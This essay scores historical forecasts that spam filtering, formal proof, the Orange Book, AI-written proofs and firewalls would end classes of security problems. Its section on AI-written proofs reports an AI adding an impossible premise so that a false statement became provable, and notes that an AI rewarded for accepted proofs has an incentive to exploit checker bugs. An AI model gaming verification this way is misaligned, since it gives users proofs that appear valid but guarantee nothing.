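# Forecasts that a new technology would end a class of security problems: the record from 1972 to 2026

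## What these forecasts claim and how they can be scored

For more than fifty years, computer scientists, executives and security companies have forecast that a new technology would end some kind of security problem. The technologies include mathematical proof that a program is correct, firewalls (filters between a private network and the internet), programming languages that rule out certain mistakes, digital certificates, blockchain and, in the last decade, artificial intelligence. How often did these forecasts come true, and what does that record imply for current forecasts about AI? Some people now forecast that AI will find and repair software flaws until attackers have hardly any left to use, while others forecast that it will give attackers new flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

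Readers can judge a forecast by asking an expert or by counting how often similar past forecasts came true. People who study forecasting call those past cases a reference class and the share that came true the base rate. The base rate is only as reliable as the rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, and that rule takes some work to define for security forecasts.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do. For example, a web shop might insert whatever a visitor types in its search box straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a database command instead of a product name may then get the whole customer list. The vulnerability is the careless handling of the search text. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for using a vulnerability. In this example, it is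 the exact text to type, or a small program that sends that text to thousands of shops.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it or has released a fix. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch (a corrected version of the software) but remains on systems whose owners have not updated. Updating protects against n-days but not against a zero-day that has no patch.

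A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Yearly CVE totals count the vulnerabilities that people found and reported, which may be a small part of those that exist.

A class of security problems is a group of problems with the same cause. The web shop's flaw belongs to the SQL injection class, named after the language programs use to communicate with databases. Buffer overflows are another class, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites the memory next to it. Password phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into entering a password, is also a class, although it requires no software flaw.

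### Four parts and four grades

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a technology, a class of problems, a scope and a date. The scope is the set of systems and users it covers, such as one company's products or the whole internet. An invented example is that memory-safe languages will end buffer overflows in a particular phone operating system by 2035. Without a date, a forecast can never fail, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Without a scope, success inside one company and failure everywhere else can be cited as evidence for and against the same forecast. If the class is missing ("software will be secure"), each side can pick its own examples, and if the technology is missing, nobody can tell what deserves the credit. Most published forecasts leave out at least one of the four.

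The grade depends on how far the class fell within the claimed scope, from its level when the forecast was made to the latest usable figure before December 2026:

- Ended: the class fell by 90% or more.
- Reduced: it fell by 50% to 90%.
- Not reduced: it fell by less than 50%, or it grew.
- Unscorable: the forecast is too vague to test, or nobody collected usable figures.

A problem counts as "ended" if it fell by at least 90%. The threshold is below 100% because old systems stay in use for decades, so a technology could eliminate the problem everywhere else and still fall short. The cut-offs are conventions, and falls of 51% and 89% get the same grade, so the size of the fall matters as much as the grade.

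Two further questions are scored separately. The first is whether the forecast came true by its own date. A class of problems can end twenty years late, which still helps users but counts against the forecaster. The second is whether there was displacement, meaning that attackers moved to another method or target when one closed. For example, after a street fits better door locks, burglars may force fewer doors but break more windows, so that forced doors decline as a class while householders lose just as much.

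### What to count

The number of CVEs is the easiest figure to obtain, but it rises when people search harder, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that software has become worse. In an extreme case, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reported 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Software is unlikely to have become twice as faulty in seven months. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the pace of discovery and the types of vulnerability that people discover. Splitting the count by who reports the vulnerabilities, as Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* data page does for the years since 2020, is a partial remedy.

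Counts can also fall because reporting becomes harder. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 81,710 spam campaigns in the third quarter of 2025 and 45,355 in the fourth in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. The group linked the 44% drop to mail systems that stopped users from forwarding suspicious messages to it.

A class's share of all vulnerabilities avoids part of this trouble, since extra searching ought to raise every class together. But a share also falls when other classes grow. The total number of disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, so a class with the same number in both months would have seen its share drop by 53%, enough to be graded "reduced".

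A count of exploited vulnerabilities, those that attackers are known to have used, is a closer measure of actual harm. Google's analysts counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, a monthly rise of about two thirds. They attributed the rise to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, and saw no "flood of new zero-days". *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used few of the AI-discovered flaws by July. Counting CVEs and counting exploited vulnerabilities could therefore lead to quite different grades for the same year. The count of exploited vulnerabilities covers only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it gives a flaw used once against one embassy the same weight as a flaw used against a hundred thousand companies.

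Money lost is the measure closest to what most people care about, but it is also the hardest to attribute to one class of security problem. Many victims don't report their losses. A single fraud may involve a phished password, an unpatched server and an inattentive bank, and there is no way to divide the loss among them. Losses also grow as more business moves online, even if each transaction becomes safer.

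### Bill Gates and the end of spam

Spam is unsolicited bulk email. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told a small audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." He named a class of security problem and a date, and CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* also listed the technologies, all of which would have made bulk sending harder or more expensive.

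The forecast was based on sender authentication. Email lets anyone write any address in the "from" line. MIT Technology Review explained in 2005 that Microsoft's scheme, Sender ID, checks whether the server sending a message is on a list of machines authorised to send mail for that address. A filter can treat a message that fails the check as suspect.

The next idea was a puzzle. The sender's computer would have to do a calculation lasting several seconds before the receiving system accepted the message. Someone who writes twenty emails a day would never notice. At five seconds a message, though, one computer can send at most 17,280 a day, and a mailing of ten million would tie up about 580 machines for a day. (Gates also mentioned a variant that only a human could solve.)

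He expected paid postage to help most. Recipients would set an amount that strangers had to put at risk to reach them. They would collect it only if the message was junk, so a long-lost relative would pay nothing.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years*, Gates said that filters would not be the "magic solution" to spam, because spammers got past them with random words in the subject line and pictures in place of text.

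CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that neither sender authentication nor postage had made much progress by the deadline. The working group on an authentication standard had broken up in September 2004. Microsoft had applied for a patent on the technology, and some members did not want its lawyers controlling an industry standard, according to Salon's *How Microsoft is losing the war on spam* (2005). Postage depended on authentication, since nobody can bill a sender they cannot identify. A more basic problem for both puzzles and postage was that about 70% of spam in early 2004 came from home computers that viruses had taken over, so the owners of those computers would have supplied the computing time or received the bill. Laurie and Clayton estimated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam, and concluded in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* that the approach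 would fail. An analyst told Prince (2009), in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, that companies sending a lot of legitimate email did not want to solve puzzles.

In November 2004 Gates again hoped to have spam under control within two years, which pushed back his earlier target date. Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) reported his renewed hope in an amused tone.

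Estimates of spam's share of all email in January 2004 ranged from about 40%, in the Irish Examiner, to about 60%, a figure from the filtering company Brightmail in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. At the deadline, the best data came from mail operators, who pooled their figures in MAAWG's *Email Metrics Program* (2006). They classed 80.6% of mail as abusive in the last quarter of 2005 and 80.3% in the first quarter of 2006. The share reached 89% to 92% in 2008 and was still between 87% and 90% from 2012 to mid-2014, according to M3AAWG (2014), the same group renamed.

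These figures have the faults already described. MAAWG's *Email Metrics Program* (2009) replaced an earlier range of 84% to 86% with the higher one only because the survey now covered more mailboxes. The operators count what they block or tag, so a better filter pushes the share up. A share near its ceiling also hides growth: between early 2006 and mid-2014 it rose by ten points, while blocked or tagged messages per mailbox went from 950 a quarter to 9,099. (The set of operators changed in between, so the near-tenfold rise is a rough figure.)

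Spam's share of email did fall later. The security company Kaspersky measured an average of 85.2% in 2009, and Kaspersky (2026) put the share at 44.99% for 2025. That is a fall of 47%, which narrowly grades as "not reduced". The number of spam messages per legitimate message, calculated from the same figures, fell from 5.8 to 0.8, or by 86%, which easily grades as "reduced". Neither calculation measures the amount of spam, which would not have changed if people and companies sent seven times as much legitimate mail in 2025 as in 2009. The proper starting point, however, is 2004, when Brightmail put the share at 60%. From there the fall is 25% by share and 45% by ratio, so the grade is "not reduced" either way.

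Ryan Hamlin, who ran Microsoft's anti-spam programmes, disagreed in January 2006. He said that solving spam meant containing it until it had only a minor effect on inboxes, and that the forecast had come true for people with advanced filters, according to a Seattle Post-Intelligencer report quoted in Slashdot's *Has Microsoft 'Solved' Spam?* (2006). At least one independent analyst agreed with him then. A year after Davos, a Microsoft director had said that filters caught 85% of spam on the company's own 80,000 desktops, according to InternetNews' *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*. The case has since become stronger: by October 2023 Gmail was stopping more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

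| Reading of "solved" | Evidence | By January 2006 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers stop sending it | About 60% of mail in January 2004 (Datamation), 44.99% in 2025 (Kaspersky) | Missed | Not reduced |
| Users with a good filter stop seeing it | Filters caught 85% at Microsoft in 2005 (InternetNews), over 99.9% at Gmail in 2023 (SiliconANGLE) | Reduced | Ended |

The inbox reading measures the fall in spam against a user with no filter. But in November 2003, two months before Davos, Gates had written that Microsoft's new filter was blocking as much as 95% of spam. If that was right, the filter's users already met the standard for "ended" when he made the forecast.

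The wording allows both readings. In support of the inbox reading, a Microsoft spokesman said at the time of the speech that spam would fall to "a very manageable level", so the company did not invent the softer version in 2006. But every measure Gates was counting on acts on the sender, and he had played down the one technology that acts on the inbox. The first reading fits the speech better, so the grade for this forecast is "not reduced", with its date missed. One of his ideas, sender authentication, did eventually help filters. Gmail began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail in February 2024, and an earlier, looser rule had already cut unauthenticated messages to its users by 75%.

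Displacement is harder to settle. The analyst who thought spam was solved in 2006 worried instead about messages that carry malicious code or try to steal an identity. Kaspersky found malicious attachments in 0.85% of emails in 2009. For 2025 it reported 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments, 15% more than in 2024, and described attackers who use an email only to draw the victim into a messaging app or a phone call. APWG counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. Some displacement is likely, but its size is unknown because no series covers the whole period in the same units.

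## Mathematical proof of security, from 1972

The oldest of these forecasts concerned how to let people with different security clearances share one computer, a problem that few people outside the American armed forces had in 1972. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s served many users at once and held all their programs and data in the same main memory. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, warned a 1967 conference that such a computer must treat every user's program as hostile.

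According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), Major Roger Schell of the US Air Force commissioned a panel in February 1972 under James Anderson, a computer consultant. The panel reported in October that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely keep information with different classification levels on one computer. Teams sent to break into existing systems had always succeeded. The panel thought that patching the flaws these teams found was difficult, expensive and probably futile.

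### The security kernel

The panel adopted an idea of Schell's. Designers would put every decision about access into one small program at the core of the operating system, the security kernel. Any other program must go through the kernel to read or change a file, and the kernel checks each request against a list of permissions. The rest of the operating system can then be large and full of mistakes, because none of them can give access to a file that the kernel protects. Schaefer recalled in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that researchers repeated "almost as a mantra" that if trustworthy people wrote the kernel, an enemy could write everything else.

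The panel required that the kernel be tamperproof, that no request be able to bypass it, and that it be small enough for complete analysis and testing. The MITRE Corporation, a research body working for the Air Force, built a demonstration kernel of about 1,000 instructions in some 20 subroutines.

At that size, people could imagine proving the kernel correct. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. Unlike tests, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought of trying. The panel expected proof techniques to show that a kernel matched its security rules, but considered proving a whole operating system far beyond what people could do by hand.

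A proof of security first required a definition of "secure", which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed between 1972 and 1976. Their definition had two main rules. Under the first, a user with a secret clearance may read secret, confidential and unclassified files but not top-secret ones. Under the second, a program that is reading a file may write only to files of the same or a higher classification. Without the second rule, a hostile program running on behalf of a cleared user could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one that anybody could read.

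Bell and LaPadula then proved a theorem about how a system changes. The system starts in state z₀, and each request moves it to a next state, z₁, then z₂ and so on. If z₀ obeys the rules, and no request the kernel grants can turn a state that obeys them into one that doesn't, then z₁ obeys the rules because z₀ did, z₂ because z₁ did, and so on for every later state. An evaluator can therefore check each kind of request once instead of imagining every possible attack. A kernel with 20 subroutines has about 20 kinds of request.

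In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that, because of this, "the kernel design is penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered. He attached the condition that the kernel precisely follow the model, and most of the later trouble came from that condition.

### What a proof covers

A proof of security connects several descriptions of a system, from what people want down to the electronics:

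1. **From intention to specification.** Somebody writes down in mathematical terms what the system should do, or which rules it must never break. No proof can check this step, because an intention is not a mathematical object.
2. **From rules to design.** A proof shows that the detailed design obeys the rules. Specialists call this design proof.
3. **From design to code.** A further proof shows that the program text does what the design requires. This is code proof.
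4. **From code to machine instructions.** A compiler translates the program text into instructions for the processor, and it may translate wrongly.
5. **The assumptions underneath.** The processor must behave as its description states, and the software that checks the proof must itself be correct.

A proof about a program guarantees only what the specification states. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a file compressor with a proof that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns the original. That property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it, so a guarantee of smaller files needs a separate specification.

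Bell and LaPadula's rules had gaps of the same kind. The program that sends documents to the printers, for example, must read top-secret files, so under the rules it could never put an unclassified document in the unclassified printer's queue. Designers had to exempt such programs and then show separately that each was trustworthy.

Information could also leak through routes the rules did not cover. A system normally stops one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A hostile program with top-secret access can therefore open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, while an outside accomplice tries to write to the file and notes each refusal. The program breaks neither rule. Developers in the 1970s found that they could slow such covert channels but could not remove them all.

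In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which answered any request by downgrading everything in the system to the lowest grade. He claimed that one could prove the theorem for this plainly insecure system, though specialists disputed whether the example refuted the model. The rules also got in the way of ordinary work. Lipner wrote in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that when the same laboratory tried them in a military email system, the result was almost unusable.

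### The Orange Book stops at the design

Proving code was very slow. SRI International, a research institute in California, began a "Provably Secure Operating System" (PSOS) in 1973. Its specification ran to 400 pages. By 1980 the project's own report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel and never finished.

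On one benchmark project, a network device with a little over 4,000 lines of code, highly trained specialists each verified two to six lines a day. At that rate, one person would have needed three to eight years for the device and 33 to 100 years for a kernel of 50,000 statements, the size that Digital Equipment Corporation later reached. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

These figures shaped the government's standard, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which the Department of Defense published in August 1983. Known as the Orange Book after its cover, it sorted products into classes from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, which required proof of the design. Early drafts had a class A2 that also required proof of the code, but the writers removed it because, as Schaefer put it, a class beyond the state of the art made no sense.

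Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, two specialists in automated proof, objected in 1985 that a proved design gave no reason to trust a program until somebody had shown that the program implemented the design. In some government projects, one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specifications, and Boyer and Moore called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI instead wanted to use proof on designs, where he thought it would expose the most flaws for the effort. He argued that by the time anybody had proved a system from the hardware up, its maker would be selling a version three or four releases newer, and that a code proof was useless if the specification was wrong.

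Both objections have held up. Verification has most often been useful for finding mistakes, as Neumann said. Boyer and Moore's objection defeated the forecast, because Schell's condition was that the kernel follows the model, and class A1 did not establish that.

### Few buyers

The Orange Book was written in the expectation that makers would have their existing products evaluated at C2, add labels for classified data to reach B1, and then start on the provable systems at the top of the scale. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. According to Lipner's figures, the government completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, and only four were at A1.

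Digital's VAX security kernel shows what went wrong. Digital began planning it in 1981 and kept the development computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. The kernel did well in field tests from late 1989, and its developers thought it could earn an A1 rating, although they never finished the formal specification. Digital cancelled it in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, said the market was too small. The computers the kernel ran on were by then slow and expensive, it did not support Ethernet (the usual way of connecting office computers), and customers were moving from shared machines to their own workstations. Export controls would have hampered sales even to NATO allies.

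Honeywell had the same experience with SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. The company sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it. Honeywell considered a successor but dropped the formal work after its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, which required no formal proof.

Proof and evaluation took years, so the products came out late and expensive, and buyers preferred newer, cheaper and less secure ones. Low sales raised the price of each copy further. The evaluators also settled unclear points in the standard with rulings that, by Schaefer's account, always seemed to add requirements. Government agencies asked for strong security in their tenders and then waived it. Banks wanted protection against unauthorised changes to their records, and had no use for a system built around military clearances.

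The government lowered its aim with a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 required individual log-ins, permissions and audit records, but no proof. The policy did increase the supply of evaluated products, though 46 of the 76 evaluations came after 1992. By the late 1990s, when people had begun finding flaws in commercial software for a living, it was clear that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others", as Lipner wrote. Since nearly all of those products had no proof behind them, their record is evidence against the evaluation scheme but only weak evidence about proof itself.

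### Software that grew without proof

In the 1970s many computer scientists also argued that software could not grow much larger without proof, because errors would accumulate until big programs collapsed. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Tony Hoare of Oxford, a founder of program proof, asked why "twenty years of pessimistic predictions" had proved wrong.

The prediction had started from reasonable numbers, since professional programs reached customers with about one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, which engineers updated thousands of times a year. Software errors caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

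Hoare credited ordinary engineering: strict management, design reviews, testing, and repairs to products already in use. Formal methods had played a small direct part, although they had given programmers useful concepts. To explain why repairing errors one at a time works at all, Hoare compared errors to mosquitoes. People swat the few that bite at once and can live with the rest, which hardly ever bite.

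That explanation holds for accidental failures, but an attacker looks for the bugs that rarely cause failures and triggers them deliberately. A telephone exchange can therefore be extremely reliable and still easy to break into. Hoare's paper refutes the forecast that large software would be impossible without proof, but it doesn't settle whether large software can be secure without proof.

### Code proof arrives: seL4 and CompCert

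The kind of code proof abandoned in the Orange Book was achieved in 2009 for seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) of about 8,700 lines of C code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the result as a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification states, for every input. Writing the specification alone took experts years.

The size of seL4 matters because larger kernels are generally harder to verify. SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines and relied on about as many lines of trusted software outside it. Digital's kernel had almost 50,000 statements. Observers in Europe had already concluded that the American systems were hard to prove partly because they did too much.

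The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that it translates programs correctly into machine instructions. They proved this for each construct of the language, then extended the result to whole programs by induction, since every program is built from those constructs. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues reported in *Software is Infrastructure* (2025) that the proven compiler also allowed Airbus to cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

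At Hoare's rate of one to ten errors per thousand lines, an ordinary program the size of the seL4 kernel would reach customers with between 9 and 87 errors. The proof shows that the kernel's C code never departs from its specification, so long as the assumptions hold. Flaws can still lie in the specification or the assumptions, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, pointed out that both seL4 and CompCert had bugs despite years of scrutiny by other researchers. The proof also does not cover the applications that run on the kernel.

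### Proofs written by AI

For fifty years the main obstacle was the cost of specialists, and AI has removed much of that cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) put the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods.

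OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explained the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically turned each test into a specification that required the program to run without crashing on every input of up to 64 megabytes, not just the inputs tested. Claude then wrote the proof for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or some 33 per instruction.

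The proofs concern the compiled machine instructions, so readers need not trust the compiler, only the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles considers that a large amount to take on trust. The instructions were for RISC-V, a processor design that few personal computers or servers use, and the proofs do not carry over to versions compiled for other processors.

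Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. Neumann had recommended using proof in this way, but for designs instead of code.

The property proved is much weaker than seL4's. A program that never crashes can still disclose one customer's records to another. The web shop with the SQL injection flaw runs without crashing while the visitor copies its customer list. Memory-safe programming languages also give part of this guarantee, with far less work for new code. For one component, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the stronger property that the code conforms to the published standard.

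AI has also made it easy to produce proofs of the wrong thing. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, it returned roughly the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. That version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus reported that specifications written by leading AI models scored close to 100% for correct form but about 46% for agreement with the real program. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still needed, but the figures come from other researchers.

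In one example, researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and asked for a formal version. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The system wrote a version in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the formal version could be proved. In a security proof, the same mistake might be an assumption that no input satisfies. The checker would accept the proof, but the program would be as vulnerable as before.

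The checkers have flaws too. Lean, a proof checker popular with mathematicians, relies on a small kernel that checks every step, for much the same reason that Anderson's panel wanted a small kernel. On 1 August 2026 Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, published an account of a soundness bug in that kernel, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advised that a Lean proof is still an important signal, but that readers should run extra tests on proofs written by AI. In many cases nobody had yet run such tests systematically. An AI system rewarded for any accepted proof has an incentive, which human authors seldom had, to find such a bug.

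New forecasts have followed the new tools. Bernardi and colleagues quoted a White House report's claim that formal methods offer a way to "eliminate, not just mitigate, entire bug classes". A podcast by Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, in which de Moura discussed a fully verified software stack, was subtitled "the End of 'Trust Me' Code". Keles wrote in December 2025 that AI was making verification mainstream, and in November 2026 that it had become mainstream. He cited new companies, the work on the 123 libraries and the interest of leading software developers.

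Keles also estimated that AI had multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and wanted people to stop using the phrase and instead state which property of which program has been proved. Other supporters plan on a modest scale. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommended starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. The adoption plans matter because SCOMP and the VAX kernel failed for lack of adoption, which cheaper proofs alone do not fix.

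### Grades

| Forecast | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proven kernel design is penetration-proof (Schell, 1979) | Systems built on such a kernel | Unscorable | No usable count of break-ins |
| Makers will move up to proven systems and so solve the clearance problem (Orange Book's planners, 1983) | US military computers | Not reduced | 4 of 76 evaluations at A1 |
| Software can't grow large without proof (1970s, recalled by Hoare) | All software | Failed, but names no class to grade | Systems of tens of millions of lines by 1996 |
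| Formal methods can eliminate whole classes of bug (White House report) | None stated | Unscorable | No date or scope |
| AI is making verification mainstream (Keles, 2025) | Software development | Unscorable | Concerns adoption, not a class of problem |

The "not reduced" rating for the Orange Book's planners is inferred from how few verified systems were sold, because nobody counted leaks between clearance levels. The Department of Defense had over two million computers by the mid-1990s, while Honeywell had sold fewer than 30 of its original A1 system, so proof reached too few machines to have halved the problem. The problem did become less important as people got their own computers, but that happened because hardware became cheap, and the military's worries moved to the networks connecting those computers.

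The proofs of seL4 and of the 123 libraries would count as "ended" for the properties they cover, in the exact versions the researchers proved. Both announcements came after the proofs, so they were not forecasts and do not belong in a base rate.

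## Firewalls, from the early 1990s

The builders of proven systems tried to make the computer itself trustworthy, while the people who built the first firewalls assumed that most computers would stay full of flaws and tried to stop attackers from connecting to them. All traffic between the private network and the internet is meant to pass through the firewall, which should let through only what the owner's policy allows and withstand attack itself.

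### How a firewall filters traffic

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry a label with the sender's and receiver's addresses. The label also has port numbers, which show what service the packet is for. Mail servers, for example, receive mail on port 25. A packet filter compares each label with a list of rules, from the top down, and either passes the packet or drops it.

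Writing the rules is harder than it looks. Bill Cheswick and Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories gave an example in *Firewall Gateways* (1994), a chapter of their book on firewalls. A company wants its staff to be able to send mail to anyone, so the administrator allows all traffic between its computers and port 25 on outside machines. But outsiders choose the port numbers on their own machines, so an attacker can send from port 25 and reach any port on any computer in the company. Every packet in a conversation except the first normally carries a marker, and the remedy is to accept outside packets only if they have it. Outsiders can then continue a conversation but can't start one.

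Attackers can forge the marker, and a simple filter cannot detect the forgery because it keeps no record of earlier packets. A firewall with stateful inspection checks the first packet of a conversation against the rules, records the conversation if they allow it, and drops later packets that belong to no recorded conversation. The Israeli company Check Point released the first commercial product of this kind, FireWall-1, in 1994, according to the company's *At the beginning of things*.

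With an application proxy, an outsider connects to a program on the firewall instead of directly to a computer inside. The program handles one service, such as mail, and passes on what it accepts. The owner then has to examine a few programs closely instead of those on thousands of computers. But every service needs its own proxy, and often new software for the users, so companies used proxies only for the most important services.

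All of these designs rest on the assumption that everyone on the inside can be trusted and anyone on the outside may be an enemy, as Bellovin spelled out in *Distributed Firewalls* (1999).

### What the sellers promised and the builders warned

In October 1994 Secure Computing, an American security company, announced its Sidewinder firewall under the headline "The Internet has become a safe place to do business". The company had invited hackers to attack a Sidewinder machine, and said that nobody had broken in after two weeks and hundreds of attempts. Klaus (1994), in *Hackers Out of Business?*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list for security specialists. He added that people he knew had mostly been unable to reach the machine, and that he too could secure a computer by disconnecting it. According to Tech Monitor, the company claimed some months later that its site was "100% hacker-proof"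 and had survived 800 attempts.

Other sellers were as confident. According to Tech Monitor (1995), Check Point believed it had network security "nailed" and could move on to problems such as encryption. *Vendor bets on its firewall* (GCN, 2001) reported that an Australian company guaranteed that its product was "100 percent impenetrable". Many buyers knew little about firewalls. *Firewalls 1996 to 2008* (Cobb's Blog, 2008) describes a 1996 conference where several people had bought a firewall for their company but weren't yet sure where to put it.

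The trade paper FCW (1998) tested the claims by inviting specialists from two accounting firms and a security company to attack four firewalls for a week each. None got through. One firewall froze under an attack meant to overload it but still kept the intruders out. The attackers learned more about the network than they should have, including which services it was running. FCW still called it a "popular myth" that a firewall makes a network completely secure, because any permitted traffic gives attackers a route. One tester said that the web, mail or file server was usually what was compromised, because people had set it up badly.

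So the sellers had some evidence that their products resisted attack, but buyers wanted a safe network. Firewall builders had distinguished the two from the start. Cheswick and Bellovin wrote that a firewall gives almost no protection against flaws in the programs whose traffic it lets through. Their own firewall had passed mail with malicious header lines that could trigger a flaw in the mail software on computers behind it. Blocking the known flaws would still have left those computers exposed to flaws discovered later.

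Marcus Ranum, another firewall builder, said much the same at about that time in *Thinking About Firewalls*, where he described a firewall as reducing the area at risk to a single point of failure. He thought this worthwhile, since any sizeable network has a few computers that even an unskilled attacker can break into. But an attacker who took over the firewall could open the whole private network, perhaps without leaving a trace. Ranum warned that a firewall whose owner did not keep up with new attacks might become "the next Maginot Line", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went round in 1940.

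### Why the perimeter leaked

Some attacks bypassed the firewall. Ranum pointed out that one employee with a fast modem could connect a private network to the internet without anyone's permission. Laptops later provided another way around the firewall. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* described computers that were taken out of the company, infected on a public network and then brought back inside.

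Other attacks went through the firewall in traffic it had to allow. Staff could also hide forbidden traffic inside permitted traffic, a trick called tunnelling. Ranum had done this himself by disguising a connection as requests to look up internet addresses. Cheswick and Bellovin regarded unauthorised tunnels as a management problem that no technology would solve.

Many firewalls also had bad rules. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University had found frequent errors in 37 rule sets from 2001, but that was a small sample from one maker's firewalls, and companies might have improved since. He therefore examined 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005 in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's. He looked for 36 kinds of error, all breaches of established guidelines, and counted each kind at most once per firewall.

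He found that 42% of the firewalls let outsiders reach Microsoft's file- and printer-sharing services, a common route for worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer). More than 60% had a rule that let some computers use any service at any destination. Newer versions of the firewall products had no fewer errors.

Errors increased with complexity. For a Check Point firewall, Wool defined complexity as the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of machines and groups that the rules could refer to. The number of errors was roughly 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10. A firewall with the median values in his sample, which were 79 rules, 4 connections and 572 machines and groups, has a complexity of 888 and a predicted 14 errors. A firewall ten times as complex would have a predicted 22. The rule sets came from companies that wanted an audit and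 were willing to buy software for it, so they may be worse than average.

By then nearly every large organisation had a firewall. *IT Must Be More Vigilant About Security, Survey Shows* (Schneier, 2001) reported that 95% of the organisations in an annual American survey had one, yet 64% had suffered some kind of unauthorised access and 40% said that hackers had penetrated their systems. The survey shows that having a firewall did not guarantee security, but it can't show how many attacks firewalls stopped, because respondents answered from memory and too few lacked a firewall to make a comparison.

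### Forecasts that firewalls would disappear

By 1999 some people had concluded that firewalls were obsolete, or unnecessary for anyone who used cryptography. Bellovin agreed that the perimeter was weakening. Business partners had access to internal networks, staff connected from home, and a firewall could not read encrypted traffic. But he thought firewalls were still needed, because most security problems came from faulty programs. In 1998 CERT, an American centre for computer emergencies, issued 13 warnings, nine of them about buffer overflows. Encryption doesn't prevent those, since an attacker can send the oversized data over an encrypted connection, but a firewall can stop the attacker from connecting.

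Steven Bellovin proposed keeping the firewall's rules but enforcing them on every computer. In this distributed firewall, an administrator writes one policy, and management software copies it to all the machines, including laptops away from the office. Machines identify each other by cryptographic certificates instead of by their place in the network. The policy can make an ordinary office computer accept mail connections only from the company's mail gateway, so an attacker who has taken over one computer can't exploit a flaw in another's mail software.

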